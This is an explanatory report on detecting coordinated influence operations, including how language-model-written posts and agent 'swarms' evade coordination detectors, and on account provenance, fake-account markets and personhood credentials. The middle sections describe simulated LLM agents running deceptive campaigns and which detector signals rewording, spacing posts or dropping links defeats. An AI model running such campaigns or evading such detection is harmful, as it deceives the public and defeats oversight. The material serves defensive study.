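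Tests of these methods usually exclude accounts that post very little. Silva and colleagues required each account to have at least ten posts containing the relevant kind of item, and at least ten different items that other accounts also used. Only about half of the nine campaigns' roughly 9,800 accounts met these conditions for reposts, hashtags or links. In one Iranian campaign, 227 of 2,519 did. The rule makes sense because two accounts with one action each can't show a pattern, but it means that the benchmark scores don't measure how well the methods detect single-comment accounts like many of Sneer Review's.

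*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that a classifier performs worse when applied to campaigns it hasn't seen before, or to legitimate communities that also act together.

### Activists, fans and newsrooms

People often coordinate openly. A union asks its members to post the same hashtag at noon, fans of a singer agree to promote a new song, and twenty reporters share their newspaper's front-page story within minutes of each other. A "share" button can also cause a false match by giving thousands of strangers the same prewritten sentence, which Pacheco and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on similar text alone.

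The paper's results include several groups that may have been honest. On one day in October 2018, the largest hashtag cluster had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent a message to the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts linking to an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates. The method correctly identified accounts that were acting alike, but it couldn't show whether they were hiding anything.

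A null model removes some false positives, mainly accounts that are similar because they are very active or share popular items, but it can't remove those that arise from common interests. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 links in the earlier discussion are about the toll, and that two residents who oppose it each share ten of those 50. On average they will have two links in common, even if they have never heard of each other. Under a null model in which everyone chooses from all 1,000 links, the probability of having at least two in common is 0.4%, so the pair looks suspicious. If the two residents choose only from the 50 links about the toll, the probability rises to 65%.

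Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores topics, communities and time. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing suspected accounts with other accounts that express the same opinion, instead of with everyone in the discussion. This only helps if enough honest people hold that opinion. If an operation has filled the comparison group with its own accounts, those accounts will look normal.

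A large operation can distort the weights in the same way. If three of 10,000 accounts share a link, the formula gives the link a weight of 8.1. If an operation uses 500 accounts to share it, the weight falls to 3.0 because the link looks popular.

Even a perfect null model could show only that the accounts were not independent. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, a study of tweets about the 2019 British election, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) treat accounts joined by the top 1% of similarity scores as coordinated. They don't call these accounts inauthentic, because the data can't show whether the accounts were what they seemed. The researchers who collected the tweets had searched for hashtags such as #VoteLabour and #VoteConservative, which sincere party supporters had good reason to use at the same time.

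Malkamäki and colleagues likewise warn that accounts can look coordinated because they are reacting to the same event, or because civil society groups are drawing attention to the same issue. They think coordination alone is unlikely to amount to strategic misrepresentation, their term for deliberate and undisclosed distortion. The toll opponents might be neighbours in a residents' group, and showing that a contractor invented them requires evidence about who runs the accounts.

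A cluster of linked accounts can still strengthen other evidence, because it gives investigators an independent reason to pool the accounts' posts for a watermark test. Three linked accounts with ten short comments each could together supply enough marked text for the test, but a residents' group whose members all use the same chatbot could also test positive.

### Who can get the data

To build a coordination network, an analyst needs a record of who did what and when for nearly every account in a discussion. A random sample of posts is a poor substitute because a match appears only if the sample includes both accounts' actions. Suppose two accounts have replied to the same 40 posts. A 10% sample of replies has a one in 100 chance of including both accounts' replies to a given post, so on average the analyst will see 0.4 of the 40 matches. In a 1% sample, the chance is one in 10,000.

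Posts also become unavailable over time. Pote and colleagues could retrieve only 34,185 of the 96,041 attacked tweets. The others had been deleted or made private, or belonged to accounts that no longer existed.

Platforms have the full record of their own users' activity and can run these searches at any time. Outsiders mostly work with old data. Pote's *Datasheet for “Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations”* states that Twitter's archive of removed campaigns was public only until summer 2024. Pote collected the ordinary replies in spring 2023 through Twitter's academic programme, and says that getting the same posts from X today would be prohibitively expensive. Seckin and colleagues published their comparison data partly for this reason. Researchers can test new methods on these files without paying X, but they can't look up the accounts because the files replace names and links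 with codes.

The attacked tweets came from campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Silva and colleagues still used data from Twitter's archive of these campaigns in October 2026, and wrote that most platforms' lack of transparency makes it extremely difficult to study past or current operations.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers researchers two ways to get newer data. Article 40 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Public data would be enough for most coordination networks, since comments, reposts and links are public. Non-public data could add signals that only a platform holds, such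 as the devices people use to log in.

Both routes are open only to research on systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include threats to elections and public debate, so a study of comments aimed at German voters should qualify. A study of High Five's comments to Filipino voters might not, even if both sets of comments appeared on the same platform.

Platforms have also been slow to give researchers access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable results. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Incomplete data is especially harmful when looking for coordinated accounts, because each missing post removes every match it was part of.

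A journalist without this access can copy all the comments under one video by hand, but that gives only one action for most of the accounts, which is too little for any of these methods. She would have to find the same accounts under many other videos, which is very slow to do through the public pages of most platforms.

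## How coordination detection fares when language models write the posts

Most of the campaigns in the tests above ended before ChatGPT existed, and their accounts often posted similar text. A language model can give every account its own wording of the same message at almost no extra cost. Such rewording defeats some coordination detectors completely and barely affects others, depending on which shared behaviour they measure.

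### Which signals depend on wording

| Signal | Does it depend on wording? | What would a campaign lose by giving it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Entirely | Nothing, since a model can reword every post |
| Shared phrasing | Mostly, though names and slogans survive rewording | Little, unless it wants to spread a name or slogan |
| Fixed schedules | No | Little, unless it has to answer new posts quickly |
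| Shared links | No | Nothing, unless it exists to promote a website |
| Shared meaning | Only on what the posts claim, in whatever words | Repetition of its message |
| Common targets | No | The appearance of a crowd in one place |
| Mutual amplification | No | The likes, replies and reposts that make a post look popular |
| Shared devices, internet addresses or control software | No | Money and time, since each account needs its own |

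An agent that runs an account can also decide when to post, so a campaign run by agents has less reason to keep a fixed schedule, though a campaign can vary its posting times without a language model.

A campaign has more difficulty avoiding the signals lower in the table because they come from what it is trying to do. Thirty accounts used to make a journalist look unpopular have to reply to that journalist's posts, however varied their insults are. The campaign can spread the accounts over more targets, but then fewer of them appear in any one thread.

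### Bot detectors and model-written accounts

The fox8 botnet is an early example of accounts posting text written by a language model. Yang and Menczer ran its accounts through Botometer, which scores an account using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT's release, rated the accounts as human-like. But the accounts used similar hashtags, linked to the same websites and interacted with each other, and Yang and Menczer suggested that coordination detection methods could use these patterns to find them.

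Ariyarathne and colleagues later tested coordination detection on bots whose posts were written by language models. Searching for matching posting times and searching for shared reposts each gave an F1 of 0.99. Searching for shared hashtags gave only 0.34 because it found just 21% of the bots, although every account it flagged was a bot. The test was probably too easy, because the human accounts came from four older collections and so had little chance to repost the same tweets as each other or to be active in the same weeks as the bots.

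The 2024 paper *What Does the Bot Say?* describes a test in which language models rewrote existing bot accounts to look more human. Two older detectors lost 7.7% and 10.9% of their accuracy on average, while a detector built from language models lost 2.3%.

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 new bots instead. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums, then had GPT-4o mini run the bots in a copy of those forums. The bots were told to spread false stories about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and to hide this among ordinary discussion of world news. The researchers trained eleven detectors on some of the accounts and tested them on others. They did the same with older datasets, including TwiBot-20, a collection of real Twitter accounts.

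| What the detectors used | Detectors | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics | 4 | 80–86% | 71–78% |
| Text | 1 | 71% | 51% |
| Text and account statistics | 1 | 85% | 68% |
| Network with one kind of link | 2 | 77–83% | 73–80% |
| Network with several kinds of link | 3 | 85–87% | 82–90% |

Labeling every account human would be right about 66% of the time on BotSim. The text detector did worse, and one that combined text with account statistics did hardly any better.

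Two of the three detectors in the last row were more accurate on BotSim than on TwiBot-20. Qiao and colleagues traced this to the way they built the dataset. They had collected the real users' comments in advance, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot, and a network detector could learn that one-way pattern. When the researchers reversed some of the interactions to imitate replies from people, the two best detectors became less accurate. The detectors improved again only after the researchers had reversed so many interactions that the direction of the replies once more separated bots from people.

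A later simulation, *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), gave its bots more realistic social ties. Network detectors reached F1 scores of 60–70% on these bots, compared with 85–95% on older collections. Network evidence therefore still helps when a model writes the posts, but BotSim's 90% is probably too optimistic.

### Model-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

The detectors in BotSim classify accounts as automated or not, but an honest person can run an automated account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested whether detectors can find accounts that work together when a language model writes their posts. They collected 1.07 million messages posted in 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period that included the Iran–Israel war. They then added invented channels, in campaigns of 5, 10 or 20, to their copy of the data, without posting anything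 on Telegram itself.

An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the invented channels' posts. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus four a day that pushed the campaign's message, or one a day in the quietest campaigns. The messages were about fictional organisations or were vague rumours. The researchers tried 20 combinations of wording, timing, links, campaign size and news conditions, and generated each campaign three times.

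The table gives each detector's AUC.

| What the detector looked for | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: perfect | Posts without one: no use |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | All channels posting within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
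| Similar words within six hours | Reworded posts about a named organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80; only five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Every campaign with four message posts a day: 1.00 | One message post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector used a model that turns a post's meaning into a list of numbers, which can be compared across English and Russian. It found mixed-language campaigns as easily as single-language ones, and it still worked when each channel restated the claim in its own style.

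An AUC of 0.94 sounds good, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found only one that belonged to the quiet campaign. When the quiet campaign's channels each used their own voice, the ten would usually have included none. The way the detector calculates its scores helps explain this. For two channels i and j, the strength of the connection is

w = c / √(nᵢnⱼ)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts by each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest connections.

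Suppose each version of a campaign message matches only the other versions of the same message. If two campaign channels each publish four message posts and ten cover posts a day, after two weeks they share 56 matches and have 196 posts each. Then w is 0.29, and a channel with five such connections scores 1.43. With only one message post a day, the score falls to 0.45. In a sample week of the real data, the median channel scored 0.14 and a tenth of channels scored above 0.44, so a campaign posting at the lower rate would hardly have stood out. Watching for longer would not raise its score, because matches and posts grow in proportion.

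Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of the quiet campaign's channels, when each used its own voice, also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. In a population of 195 real channels and ten campaign channels, that means about 32 false flags for eight correct ones. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The detector that compared words, by contrast, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. The channels most at risk of a false flag were those that relay the same news agencies or echo each other, openly and without deception.

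Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, so these results may not hold for comment threads. I expect the meaning detector to make more mistakes on ten-word comments, because thousands of sincere supporters also thank the president.

### Agents with a common goal

TeleTwin's campaigns followed a plan written by its researchers, but Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) let the agents choose their own actions in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They simulated a Twitter-like network of 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 imitated real Twitter users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

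In the first condition, the researchers gave the campaign agents only a goal. In the second, they also told the agents who their teammates were, and in the third, they also had the agents review their results every five rounds and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
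|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that were of teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of the agents' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Teammates' posts made up 82% of campaign agents' reposts, even when the agents didn't know who their teammates were. If the agents had chosen accounts to repost at random, the share would have been about 18%. They probably favored teammates' posts because those posts best served the goal. A common goal can therefore produce mutual amplification without anyone ordering it.

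The study did not test a detector, and its comparison may make the campaign look more distinctive than it would be in practice. The ordinary agents included two opposing camps, which had little reason to repost the same things. A fairer baseline would be 20 sincere supporters of the same candidate. The coordination was also less spontaneous than the title suggests, since according to the appendix, the second condition's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination".

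### The argument about AI swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* argues that AI agents could make current detection methods much less effective. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

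One argument is that coordination detectors depend on similarity, but agents with different personalities, slang and daily rhythms need not be similar in the ways detectors measure. Agents could also learn from the responses they get, and attackers could train them to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots movement, so a detector that relies on past patterns would keep falling behind.

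The paper also argues that agents could overcome the limits of human labour. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People ran those accounts, which limited how much they could post and how quickly they could try new approaches. Agents could work all day for years and test many versions of a message.

TeleTwin supports the first part of this argument. Its campaigns defeated three of the five detectors just by rewording posts, spreading them out and dropping links. They did this without adapting, so they were not swarms by the definition above. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' third condition were closer to swarms because they changed their strategy in response to results, but they became more alike as they did so. However, the simulation didn't penalize them for looking coordinated, so they had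 no reason to hide it.

### Why reach leaves a trace

To create a false impression of public opinion, a campaign has to put enough posts in front of the same people. It can vary the words and the personas, but if its accounts never post in the same places, push the same claim or support each other, few readers will see anything that looks like a consensus.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, provide a way to calculate how much concentration helps a detector. They test whether each pair of accounts acts on the same items at unusually close times, and turn the p-value into a score of −ln p − 1. Independent accounts have an average score of zero. If k coordinated accounts are hidden among n accounts, a practical computer search can detect that a group exists once the average score within the group exceeds the smaller of

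√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The formulas are strictly valid only for very large populations, so the following figures are rough:

| Coordinated accounts | All accounts compared | Average score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.7 |

An operation with 100 accounts can hide by splitting into five teams that never share a target, because each team is then detectable only at a score about five times as high. But if one team gathers under a video with 200 commenters, an analyst who compares only those commenters can detect it at about a seventh of that score.

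Coordinated replies can still be hard to detect from their timing. Twenty accounts that each comment once, at ordinary times, may produce no timing score. Replies were weaker evidence than reposts in the 26 older state campaigns that Iannucci and colleagues examined. Campaign accounts scored an average of 0.44 for replies to the same post and 1.61 for reposts of the same post, after adjusting for each account's usual hours of activity.

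In theory, combining M kinds of action that provide independent and equally strong signals reduces the score needed by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in practice because a typical pair of accounts had only about 1.3 kinds of action in common and different parts of an operation did different things.

A dense cluster is not enough to identify an operation either. The search found significantly dense clusters in nearly every network, including those where it missed the operation almost entirely. When the researchers pooled all the kinds of action, a median of between 4% and 22% of flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. Concentrated activity does leave a trace, but fans, news aggregators and others who concentrate their activity for honest reasons leave one too.

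In these experiments, the evidence that coordination leaves a trace is strongest for campaigns that post often or are widely reposted. In TeleTwin, four message posts a day were enough to expose every campaign, whatever its wording or timing. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, ordinary agents reposted the campaign most in the condition where the campaign agents' own reposts were most alike. Compared with the first condition, ordinary agents reposted the campaign 59% more often per post, and the similarity of the campaign agents' reposts rose from 0.28 to 0.35.

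Quiet campaigns are still an unsettled case. The swarm paper warns about agents that stay in a community for years and gradually shift its opinions, which is closer to TeleTwin's one message a day than to its four a day. Antonakaki and Ioannidis showed that such a campaign is hard to detect but did not measure whether it would persuade anybody. Harassment is another exception because it doesn't need a wide audience, but hostile replies share a target, so searching that person's replies is more likely to find them than searching the whole network.

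### What a simulated campaign can show

In a simulation, researchers know for certain which accounts belong to the campaign, which is rare on real platforms. They can also change one thing at a time. TeleTwin's result for reworded posts is convincing because the same detector worked perfectly on copied posts.

The researchers who run these tests also design the attacker. Qiao and colleagues disguised their bots' profiles, text and interactions because earlier detectors had relied on those features, so those detectors were bound to lose some accuracy. TeleTwin's channels were new and had only two weeks of history, whereas a real operation might use old accounts, employ people or change tactics after losing some of its channels. A detector that fails against a simple simulated campaign has a real weakness, but one that catches it may still miss others.

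Simulated honest users are an even bigger problem. In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had 100 agents imitate real Telegram channels and left the posts of 20 state-affiliated channels unchanged. The imitation was good in some respects. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model. But on the first day of the Iran–Israel war, that volume rose to 2.2 times its usual level in the simulation and 10.6 times in reality.

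When the researchers added campaigns to this simulated world, every detector failed. The meaning detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6, and catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant flagging more than half of the 120 others. This happened mainly because the simulated channels all used the same model to react to the same news. Their typical score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 for real channels, so the honest channels already looked like a campaign.

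In this test, the campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the same calculation as before, that alone would lower their score to about 0.40. More than a tenth of the real channels scored higher than that, so this campaign would have been hard to pick out even against a realistic background.

The test also showed how a successful campaign can cause the detector to flag honest accounts. When some of the simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them began repeating its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. The detector's score measures similarity, so it cannot distinguish accounts that a campaign controls from accounts that the campaign has persuaded.

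We can infer little about Telegram today from the failure in the simulated world, but that failure could become more relevant if honest users write more of their posts with the same few models. Their posts might then grow more alike, and the similar meaning of a campaign's posts would stand out less. Detection based on common targets and mutual amplification would not weaken in the same way, because those signals don't depend on the text.

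The swarm paper argues that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, since defenders can't see how the agents make decisions. That justifies using simulations to find weaknesses in detectors, but not to estimate how many real campaigns a detector would catch. The agent-run accounts that newspapers and platforms exposed in 2026 would be a better test of that. If platforms released those accounts' activity, along with that of ordinary accounts in the same discussions, researchers could run these detectors on campaigns they had not designed.

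## Evidence about who runs an account

Coordination detection may show that thirty accounts acted together, but thirty real neighbours and thirty personas invented by one contractor can produce the same graph. To tell them apart, investigators need facts about who runs the accounts, such as where they log in, how many accounts they control and whether they are the people they claim to be. This evidence doesn't depend on the text, so it works equally well for a ten-word comment and a long article, whether a person or a model wrote them. For the same reason, it can't show which tool wrote a post. If forty accounts presented as American all log in from one phone in Manila, the platform has strong evidence of deception but doesn't know whether the operator used ChatGPT or wrote the posts unaided.

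### What only the platform can see

When someone opens an account, the platform can record their IP address, device, and phone number or email address. It later adds their login history and, if they buy advertising, their payment details. Investigators look for accounts that share these details and for details that contradict an account's profile. They usually end up with a list of accounts that the same people seem to control, sometimes with a likely country of origin.

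| Signal | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection address | Many accounts behind one address, or an address in the wrong country | An office, a university, a traveller | Routing traffic through home or mobile connections elsewhere |
| Device | One phone with hundreds of accounts | A family phone or an internet café, if the number is smaller | Buying more phones |
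| Phone number | A number from a bulk provider | A user who doesn't want to give out a personal number | Renting numbers on ordinary SIM cards |
| Payment | A currency that doesn't fit the claimed country | An emigrant or an advertising agency | Paying a local person to buy the adverts |
| Creation pattern | Hundreds of similar names in one burst | A school or company signing up together | Buying older accounts |

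Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that lured people, mostly Americans, into gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a few devices connected to a disproportionate share of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Another network had over 575,000 accounts, most created in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing. Meta found them partly through details recorded at registration and through their Hindi names, one of which was the equivalent of "SSSSS KKKKK". Both networks served fraud rather than politics, but an influence operation could use the same kind of dormant account. A text detector has nothing to examine until such an account posts.

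The report also covers political operations. One, a commercial operation in Israel, connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which automatically posted comments that suited each conversation and made the operation's main pages look popular. Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some form, and Meta found them all through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. The report concludes that these methods still work against operations that use AI, but the cases support only the narrower claim that using AI did not prevent Meta from catching these networks.

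Technical traces can connect campaigns that are years apart. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) attributes a long series of Iranian operations, known as Endless Mayfly, to one propaganda group. The operations' websites had relied for years on a small Iranian hosting company and a limited range of internet addresses. In early 2024 the operators moved many of the sites to new addresses, apparently to hide the connection, but moving them at the same time revealed that the sites belonged together. A rare combination of website features then led Meta to a web designer who had run a core part of the first network in the series.

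These signals are much weaker when the person running the account is genuine. In the same report, Meta describes removing 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and two groups that freelance social media managers ran in several African countries, probably for clients in Russia. The Pages posed as local news outlets and had about 621,400 followers. The freelancers had authentic accounts and a real presence in the countries they targeted, and most of them probably didn't know who was ultimately paying. Meta connected them because they ran the same or nearly the same adverts, often within two days of each other, and disguised words in the same way, such as "fr@nce". When Meta removed one manager, the client could quickly hire another.

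Efforts to detect fake accounts also harm honest users. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) notes that sites most often challenge people who share an internet address, above all users of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Small error rates also affect many people on a large platform. Meta took action against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of those active each day. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of those actions was a mistake, Meta wrongly acted against 1.1 million genuine accounts. For removed posts, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the error rate at about one in ten. Users who lose accounts by mistake can't easily contest the decision, because the platform keeps its evidence secret to stop operators from learning from it.

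Outsiders who try to infer the same facts from public data can make serious mistakes. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts with a total of 6.3 million views soon claimed that Russian-run accounts supporting Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD had gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that the chart most often cited as proof measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, most of which comes from its search engine's web crawler. Accounts in communities around the AfD published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes, 4% fewer than a week earlier. In the previous eleven weeks, the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next.

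### The price of a fake account

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text it a code. Vendors get round this by using banks of SIM cards to receive codes, which they sell to anyone who wants an account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, presents an index of the vendors' prices (2025) for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarises a year of data up to July 2025. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Across all countries, the average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for TikTok. A thousand verifications for X would therefore cost an operation around $100.

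When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large vendor and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the kind of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as coming from a bulk provider, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. At the 21% rate and the average American price, a thousand working American accounts would cost only about $1,240, even if the buyer paid for every failure.

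High verification prices in one country give its citizens limited protection, because an operator can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to discuss an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are different because the phone number reveals its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The Cambridge researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. This pattern would make sense if political operations were buying local numbers, but the prices can't show who the buyers were.

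Laws can reduce the supply of phone numbers for registering accounts. By September 2025, vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties. Vendors operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

### Showing readers where an account is

In November 2025, X began showing users some of the evidence that platforms normally keep private. Its "About this account" panel shows the country or region where X believes an account operates. According to Indicator, a publication for online investigators, the panel also shows how often the account has changed its username and whether it connects through the web or a particular country's app store. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) explains that X seems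 to work out the location mainly from IP addresses and warns readers if the account may be using a VPN. Government accounts were exempt at launch.

Readers quickly found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump but operated from other countries. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, identified several in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. These accounts had helped spread misleading claims, including one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate. But a second article in Fortune (2025) found no evidence that foreign states were behind the newly exposed accounts. Information in the panel could contradict an operator's claim to be American, but it did not show who the operator was or what they wanted.

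Some of the locations were wrong. The panel placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an older location-estimation system, according to Social Media Today. X also withdrew a field showing where each account was created, which Bier said was unreliable for old accounts. Axios (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security denied a rumour that its account was in Israel and pointed out that screenshots are easy to forge. According to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*, an account that claimed to be in Gaza appeared to be in Poland, and this mismatch raised doubts about whether the account or the tool was wrong.

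The best evidence on the panel's effect comes from *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 8,200 accounts that had claimed to be in the United States and showed an interest in politics. X's panel confirmed the claimed location for half of them and contradicted it for the other half. They compared each group's posting in the seven weeks before the launch and the fourteen weeks after it. For example, if the contradicted accounts had fallen from 100 posts to 80 while the others fell from 100 to 92, the estimated effect would be a 13% reduction, since 80 is 13% less than 92.

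The measured reduction was 13.1%. It was largest for accounts in Africa (29.2%) and Asia (24.4%). Chuai and colleagues detected no reduction for accounts in Europe, where more of the users may really have moved from the United States. Replies to Americans fell by 10.3%, and toxic replies to them by 16.9%. The researchers detected no change in replies to people elsewhere, but there were so few of these that the true change could have been anything from a 14.5% fall to a 5.1% rise. It is therefore unclear whether the accounts cut their replies to Americans more than their replies to others.

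The average number of reposts and replies per post didn't measurably change. X shows the location on the profile page, not beside each post. Someone reading a comment thread will probably never see it, which is a serious weakness against comment campaigns.

The contradicted accounts also posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency, but on average they leaned neither left nor right. The panel may therefore expose foreign fraudsters at least as often as political operators. Some mismatches were innocent. Forty-one accounts counted as outside the United States because X listed them in Puerto Rico or the US Virgin Islands, which are American territories. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as one sign of risk and not as grounds for punishment. Operators can also pay to get around the display, and many vendors in the Cambridge study offered this service.

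Showing an account's location can endanger an exile or a dissident. X lets users show a broad region instead of a country. This hides the location of someone in Berlin fairly well, but a government can still see whether a critic has left the continent.

### Proving that each account has its own person

An account's location doesn't show how many other accounts the same person runs. A platform could try to find out by asking every user for an identity document and a selfie. It would then hold names and faces that thieves or governments may want, and AI can now forge convincing images of both the document and its holder. Even after a genuine check, someone other than the person who passed it may use the account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts whose stock includes some that have apparently already passed China's real-name check.

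*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a tax authority, checks that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before and gives them a single credential. They can then show any website that they hold one without revealing their name or which credential it is. The researchers say AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits.

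In one design, the credential contains a secret number that stays on the person's phone. When she joins a site, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the site that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential but reveals nothing else. If she tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse. The site can also enforce a ban this way without learning who she is. On another site, her pseudonym is different, and nobody can connect the two.

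Porcelli's design for the EU uses tokens that an issuer signs without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. In an RSA example with unrealistically small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33.

1. The user's browser picks a token, 2, and a random disguise, 5. It multiplies 2 by 5³, gets 19, and sends that to the issuer.
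2. The issuer checks that the user is a person, raises 19 to its secret power of 7, and returns the result, 13.
3. The browser removes the disguise by multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 29, which is the issuer's signature on the token.
4. A website checks the signature by raising 29 to the public power of 3. The result is 2, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 19 and 13, and the website receives 2 and 29. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the issuer and the website operator can't match their records even if they cooperate. The issuer limits how many tokens each person gets, which limits how many visitors that person can pretend to be.

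The limit can be higher than one account per person. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person, and a site may allow a few accounts per credential. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can have up to 15 accounts, and an operation with 1,000 accounts needs at least 67 people. With one issuer and one account per credential, the operation needs 1,000 people. The contractor who posted twenty comments about the road toll would need two people under the looser rule and twenty under the stricter one.

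A personhood credential doesn't show that those people live in the town. To prove that, they would need a separate residence credential, which would narrow down who they might be.

### Personhood systems in use

World, the largest deployment Porcelli discusses, scans people's irises with its own device and reports having verified about 18 million people. Its credential doesn't depend on government documents, but a private company controls enrolment, and people have to trust that company with their iris scans.

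EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, with identity data that is unique to each person in that state. Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and hand out anonymous tokens, so that websites never see the identity data. The proposal is a design, not a running service, and its limit on accounts per person will hold only once wallets stop people from enrolling with the issuer under several pseudonyms. It also does not verify a page's content, since a verified person can publish machine-written text.

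Idena is a blockchain network that paid verified people small rewards. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed the test between August 2019 and May 2022. Buying an account was also risky, because the seller could withdraw a locked deposit and destroy the account.

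People rented out their Idena accounts to "puppeteers", who paid them to solve the puzzles and took control of the accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Each account had a real, distinct person behind it, but that person often wasn't making the decisions. A founder of Idena co-wrote the paper, which makes such an unflattering finding more credible.

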